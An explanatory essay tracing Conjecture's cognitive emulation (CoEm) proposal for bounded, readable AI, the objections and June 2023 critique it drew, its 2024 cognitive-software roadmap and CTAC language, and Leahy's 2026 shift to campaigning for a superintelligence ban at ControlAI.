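Other readers criticized the plan. One argued that a single human-level mind at human speed can't solve alignment, because otherwise you could solve it yourself. Another guessed that the gap between an AI that is very helpful for alignment and one that is very dangerous is small. Together, these objections create a dilemma for Conjecture. If enough ordinary human thinking would solve the problem, Conjecture needs many fast copies of such a mind, which brings risks. If the problem takes insights beyond human reach, a CoEm that stays within its bounds won't have them.

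The first option is more promising, and it seems to be the one Leahy had in mind, but its results would be hard to check. Software can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but somebody has to judge whether the theorem describes a system we would want to live with. Leahy told Greenberg that he didn't know how to build an aligned system, or even where to start. A person in that position would find it hard to instruct a thousand CoEms, and harder to tell which of their answers was right. Leahy hoped they would help to produce an aligned system so safe that nobody could misuse it, "if that is possible though".

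## What part did the plan play in Conjecture's strategy, and what became of it?

Conjecture announced itself on 8 April 2022 as a startup that would do alignment research on a larger scale, and took up cognitive emulation only later. Its founders were Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, and most of the early staff came from EleutherAI. The backers it listed included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million that year, mostly from investors who would expect a return, and grew from four people to at least 22.

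Leahy already had experience selling AI. In 2021 he was working for Aleph Alpha, a German company that he described in The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 038* (2021) as most like a European OpenAI, though more open about its commercial interests. In the same conversation he complained that when YouTube's recommendation system goes wrong, people often have to guess at a fix. Conjecture later built much of its sales pitch on that complaint.

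In its first months, the company worked mainly on interpretability and on theories of what language models are. Besides the polytopes paper, its researchers tried sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that split a model's tangled internal activity into separate features. Two of them wrote a popular essay that described a language model as a simulator that can play many characters. Conjecture changed direction in November 2022 and later agreed with critics that its research output had been weak. Many of its interpretability researchers left after the change, including Lee Sharkey, later first author of the 2025 survey of the field's open problems. Leahy gave a talk at MIT on why interpretability might not help make AGI safe and would by default probably do more harm than good.

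In February 2023, Conjecture made cognitive emulation its "new primary safety proposal", staking the company's future on an idea that few others were working on.

### Would anyone buy it?

Conjecture needed something to sell, which is why demand for humanlike AI got its own chapter in the April interview. Conjecture set out its commercial case in July 2023. It argued that if GPT-4 gives you an answer that doesn't work, you're stuck, and if the answer is wrong, you won't know. A CoEm's readable, editable steps were meant to solve both problems. Conjecture expected such systems to slot into businesses "with ease". It had a very large market in mind, because it regarded all human labour, from writing an email to designing a spaceship, as built on the kind of thinking it wanted to copy.

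The premise is that customers will pay for a system they can inspect and correct, even if a black box is more capable. In a hypothetical case where this holds, a firm processes 1,000 insurance claims and loses £500 for every uncaught mistake. A black box makes 30 mistakes and staff catch none, so the firm loses £15,000. A CoEm makes 50, but staff catch 40 by reading its records at £5 a claim. The firm pays £5,000 for the reading and loses £5,000 to the ten uncaught mistakes, so the less accurate system saves it £5,000.

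But suppose the next black box makes only ten mistakes. It costs the firm £5,000, with nobody paid to read records, so the firm has good reason to switch back. The CoEm might improve too, since it uses language models for some steps, but the firm has to pay readers for as long as its records need reading. Demand for inspection should therefore last longest where a single mistake is very expensive or the law requires an explanation, while elsewhere it depends on black boxes staying unreliable.

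One reader of Conjecture's February post thought the company needed to study buyers as well as AI systems. Microsoft had just added a chatbot known as Sydney to its search engine, and the reader asked what it would have taken for Microsoft to release a CoEm instead. The reader suggested finding people who knew how individual managers had made that decision and how somebody's written pitch had persuaded the executives. A CoEm would have to serve those managers' actual motives, and safety might not rank high among them.

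### Competing with end-to-end training

Conjecture conceded that it was proposing "a slower path to get to AGI", and in a footnote compared the difference to that between AlphaZero and Deep Blue. This is a startling thing for a company to write about its own product, since it likens CoEms to Deep Blue, the approach that was surpassed.

A sceptical commenter went further and argued that a CoEm is harder to build than any AGI, because an AGI only has to work, by whatever means, while the builders of a CoEm also have to know why it works. The commenter added that the plan resembled what AI researchers had tried before deep learning, when they wrote rules and facts into programs by hand. In the commenter's view, it "didn't work at all" until the field switched to Magic.

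Conjecture's task was much easier than the one those researchers faced. Nobody in the 1980s could write down rules that let a program understand an ordinary letter of complaint, but the builders of a CoEm can hand that step to a language model and write the rest as code. However, the hardest steps are the most likely to end up as Magic, so the builders make their system more capable by giving up some of the understanding that was supposed to set it apart. How good this tradeoff is depends on how many such steps a task has. It looks good for checking contracts, but nobody knows how good it is for original science.

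Other readers worried that Conjecture was starting too late. One wrote that anyone who wants to compete in AGI from scratch has to start far earlier, and would have liked the project much more if Conjecture had announced it seven years before. Another replied that the public project to sequence the human genome had been running for nearly seven years when a competitor started with a different technology, and the two finished at about the same time. The example shows that a latecomer can catch up, but the competitor did so by being faster, while Conjecture had itself called its method slower.

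A third way to compete is to have the law ban rival systems. A reader asked Conjecture whether, if CoEms couldn't match end-to-end systems, the plan assumed that lawmakers would come to understand the alignment problem and ban everything that lacked a CoEm's benefits. Conjecture had not answered by June, but its founders later moved in that direction.

These objections don't show that CoEm wasn't worth trying. One commenter said the announcement "massively reduces my expectation for Conjecture's future value", because a small organisation does the most good with work that others can combine with their own, such as interpretability research, while CoEm would matter only if Conjecture had a huge success. Another commenter saw that as a reason to try it, arguing that nobody knows how to do alignment, so a plan that is very different from the rest and not obviously bad deserves a try, and that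 most fields neglect projects that will either achieve little or succeed enormously. The sceptic who thought CoEm was harder than AGI partly agreed. They thought interpretability was more promising, as were training methods that control Magic without understanding it, but plenty of people were already working on those.

This defence justifies CoEm as one bet among many, because an extra researcher probably adds more to an approach with twenty people than to one with a thousand, if the two are equally promising. But Conjecture was also presenting CoEm as a replacement for the way the whole industry built AI. For that, CoEm would have to work and other companies would have to adopt it.

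### The June 2023 critique

Two months after the podcast interview, two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on a forum for the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work. They considered cognitive emulation extremely ambitious and doubted that anyone could do it, but their main complaint was that they could not judge it. Commenters had asked for a concrete research path and for the assumptions behind the strategy, and Conjecture had not replied. The critics suggested that if the details were too dangerous to publish, the company could show them to a few trusted researchers.

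The critics were harsher about Conjecture itself. They thought most of its published research was poor, and that it had hired too quickly before finding a promising direction, which would make it harder to change course. They also saw no clear plan for reconciling safety with profit. Conjecture's product at the time was Verbalize, a transcription tool released early in 2023. The critics found it easy to use but apparently no more powerful than free alternatives. They expected that if Conjecture found a successful product, a rival could copy it using a stronger language model, and Conjecture would then have to train powerful models itself or buy them from the companies it was warning about.

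That last argument applies directly to CoEm. A company that splits work into readable steps and calls a language model for some of them needs good language models. Its rivals can split up work too, though they might not copy its restraint.

The critics also accused Leahy and Conjecture of misrepresenting themselves to funders and officials. This accusation relied on sources who had asked for confidentiality, so readers could not check it and Conjecture could not easily answer it.

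Conjecture's leaders called the document a "hit piece". They objected to its use of private conversations with the details obscured, and to its criticism of strategies the company had dropped. They said the critics had not tried to engage with the company's current direction. On cognitive emulation, the critics could fairly answer that Conjecture had published very little to engage with.

Readers of the critique also argued about the low-odds defence. One said it was wrong to fault a lab for lacking early results when its whole strategy was to make many attempts and hope for one big success. The critics replied that they liked such strategies in general, but that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to support on speculation. They asked when a funder should start to expect results. Without an answer to that question, no amount of failure could count against such a strategy.

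In their reply, Conjecture's leaders also wrote that anyone who really wanted to stop the race to build superintelligence should push for a ban and oppose the companies trying to build it.

### "Cognitive software"

In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour presented the plan as a branch of software engineering. They defined cognitive software as anything that ordinary code can't yet do but that you could expect an intern to do reasonably well from instructions on a sheet of paper. The roadmap also circulated separately under its subtitle, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*.

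Leahy and Alfour's main illustration is a story about Oracle's database, taken from a former employee's post. The program has millions of lines of confusing code, controlled by thousands of settings that interact in undocumented ways. After changing one line, a programmer has to spend days running millions of tests, then adjust the settings until the failures go away. Leahy and Alfour think AI companies are worse off, because Oracle's programmers can at least test one piece of the program by itself, which nobody can do with a neural network whose parts they don't understand. Improving a model's score on one evaluation often lowers its score on another.

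They also gave a reason for wanting readable systems that is unrelated to superintelligence. If a Facebook programmer wrote a line of code that made members of an ethnic minority 10 percent less popular, a court could find the line and the person responsible. When a neural network has the same effect, the company can blame the algorithm. This may be the best commercial argument for the idea, because a firm that answers to courts or regulators has a reason to prefer a readable system even if a black box is more accurate.

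Much of the 2023 proposal remained, including the readable steps, the human supervision and the ultimate aim of writing programs that emulate human thinking. But the order of work had changed. Cognitive emulation, previously the company's primary proposal, was now the last of five phases, the first of which was to relieve programmers of some tedious tasks.

After almost two years of research on what it called cognitive algorithms, Conjecture reported that poor infrastructure had slowed its researchers down more than a shortage of ideas. They could write clever programs, such as a writing assistant or an internal search engine, but then lost huge amounts of time to database connections and login systems. In response, the company built a platform called Tactics, which immediately turns a user's short program, or "tactic", into a service that other software can call. Conjecture demonstrated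 it with a single line asking a language model for "a random fluffy mammal".

Conjecture's programming language, CTAC, was closer to the original idea. It was inspired by Ltac, a language that mathematicians and programmers use to direct Coq, a proof checker. Ltac's "try" command attempts a step and, if the step fails, restores the whole proof to its previous state. To do that in an ordinary language, a programmer would need access to the state of the entire program. The same command would be useful with language models, because a failed step could otherwise leave wrong information for later steps to use.

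The company was considering other commands of this sort. "Reflect" would have the system review the record of its recent steps and comment on them, and "reify" would turn such a record into a new tactic. Another command would check the record for signs of trouble and stop the program until a person had reviewed it. These commands would make it easier to build a workflow that people can supervise, but they would not make the language model's own answers easier to understand. A model may also well be doing the supervising in "reflect" and the check for trouble.

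Conjecture called CTAC "an early proof of concept" and said it was far from complete. People could try it on the Tactics website, and later that month Conjecture published guides to building a text-based game and a copy of Infinite Craft, a game about combining things to make new ones. Conjecture had also developed in-house tools that examine a network's activity to help programmers debug their prompts, but these weren't ready for release.

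Conjecture said it had done a fair amount of work on the two most ambitious phases. One of these, the fourth, was about controlling what a language model learns. A model trained on code, for example, might pick up some human psychology from programmers' comments, and a builder who wanted a narrow system would need to notice and prevent that. The company reported significant progress and thought it knew "how to get all the way", but it called the research highly speculative and did not expect it to reach public products soon. Conjecture's demonstrable output on the way to cognitive emulation was therefore a set of tools for programmers. These tools fit the plan, but they don't test its central claim that builders can understand a capable system well enough to know its limits.

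One reader thought the roadmap had "lost the plot" because Conjecture used to concentrate on the danger that AI would kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity, and was now ranting about AI art and insulting useful coding tools. This is a little unfair, since Leahy and Alfour began by predicting that humanity was unlikely to survive being replaced by AI. But the reader had noticed a real change. In 2023, Conjecture hoped that CoEms would help to end the period of greatest danger before anyone deployed an AGI. The 2024 plan assumed that "we make the sensible choice to not go straight for ASI", or artificial superintelligence, and referred readers to a separate document, *A Narrow Path*, for the policies that would bring this about. Conjecture had first proposed cognitive emulation as a way to make the world safe, but the new plan was to build it in a world that politics had already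 made safer.

That assumption was optimistic. Conjecture had ruled out autonomous agents in July 2023, but other companies had not. Leahy and Alfour noted in the roadmap that Anthropic had recently released AI agents that run on a user's computer, a step they considered reckless.

Interest in the proposal continued outside the company. Surveys of AI safety research linked to it in November 2023 and December 2024. A February 2024 post offered a guess at Conjecture's vision, "triggering a narrative bifurcation", and a March 2025 post was titled "Bounded AI might be viable".

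### From building to banning

In March 2026, Leahy published a retrospective announcing that Conjecture was closing. He joined ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised, as its US director. The closure is weak evidence about whether cognitive emulation works, since a company can close for unrelated reasons. But it does mean that the organisation most committed to the idea can no longer pursue it.

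ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, according to its home page, *Superintelligent AI*. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, an interview from around the middle of 2026, Leahy said he used to be "a tech guy" and now works in politics, talking to politicians in Washington almost every day. He wants the United States to make it a crime to create superintelligence, and then to agree with China and other countries on a way to check each other's compliance.

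Leahy's opinion of the science has hardly changed since 2023. He still says AI is grown rather than written, but he now talks about a much longer wait before superintelligence could be made safe. He told the host, Joel Beasley, that the best mathematicians, scientists and philosophers might work out how to do it if they spent three generations on the problem, and that he would be open to superintelligence then. In 2023 he had guessed that the world's best physicists could understand neural networks in about ten years. The two estimates are compatible, because understanding today's networks is a smaller task than controlling a superintelligence, but the longer one makes it unlikely that a startup could finish the job before its competitors.

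According to an AI-written profile of Leahy, he said in a question-and-answer session with the campaign group PauseAI Germany in April 2026 that "most technical AI safety work makes sense after a ban", and that in the long run developers should have to prove a system safe before building it, as with nuclear reactors. An AI-written summary is poor evidence of his exact words, but these fit what he told Beasley. They are also compatible with something like cognitive emulation, since developers would need a system that people could understand in order to prove it safe.

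Beasley asked where ordinary AI ends and superintelligence begins. Leahy replied, "The true answer is we don't know, and this is why it's dangerous." He compared this to driving through thick fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where a sensible driver would pull over or go extremely slowly. ControlAI borrows its definition of superintelligence from a bill by two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Leahy paraphrased the definition as covering autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the United States government. He agreed that this is broad and said he was willing to refine it as understanding improves. He doesn't want it to cover systems like AlphaFold.

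This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it also makes such a law hard to apply. A regulator has to decide whether a planned system could do these things before anyone builds it, and Leahy has argued for years that nobody can tell what a larger black box will be able to do. Banning whole classes of system would avoid the need to predict, but it would also ban some harmless ones. For a narrower ban, a regulator would need builders to be able to say in advance what their system can't do, which is what Conjecture had set out to make possible.
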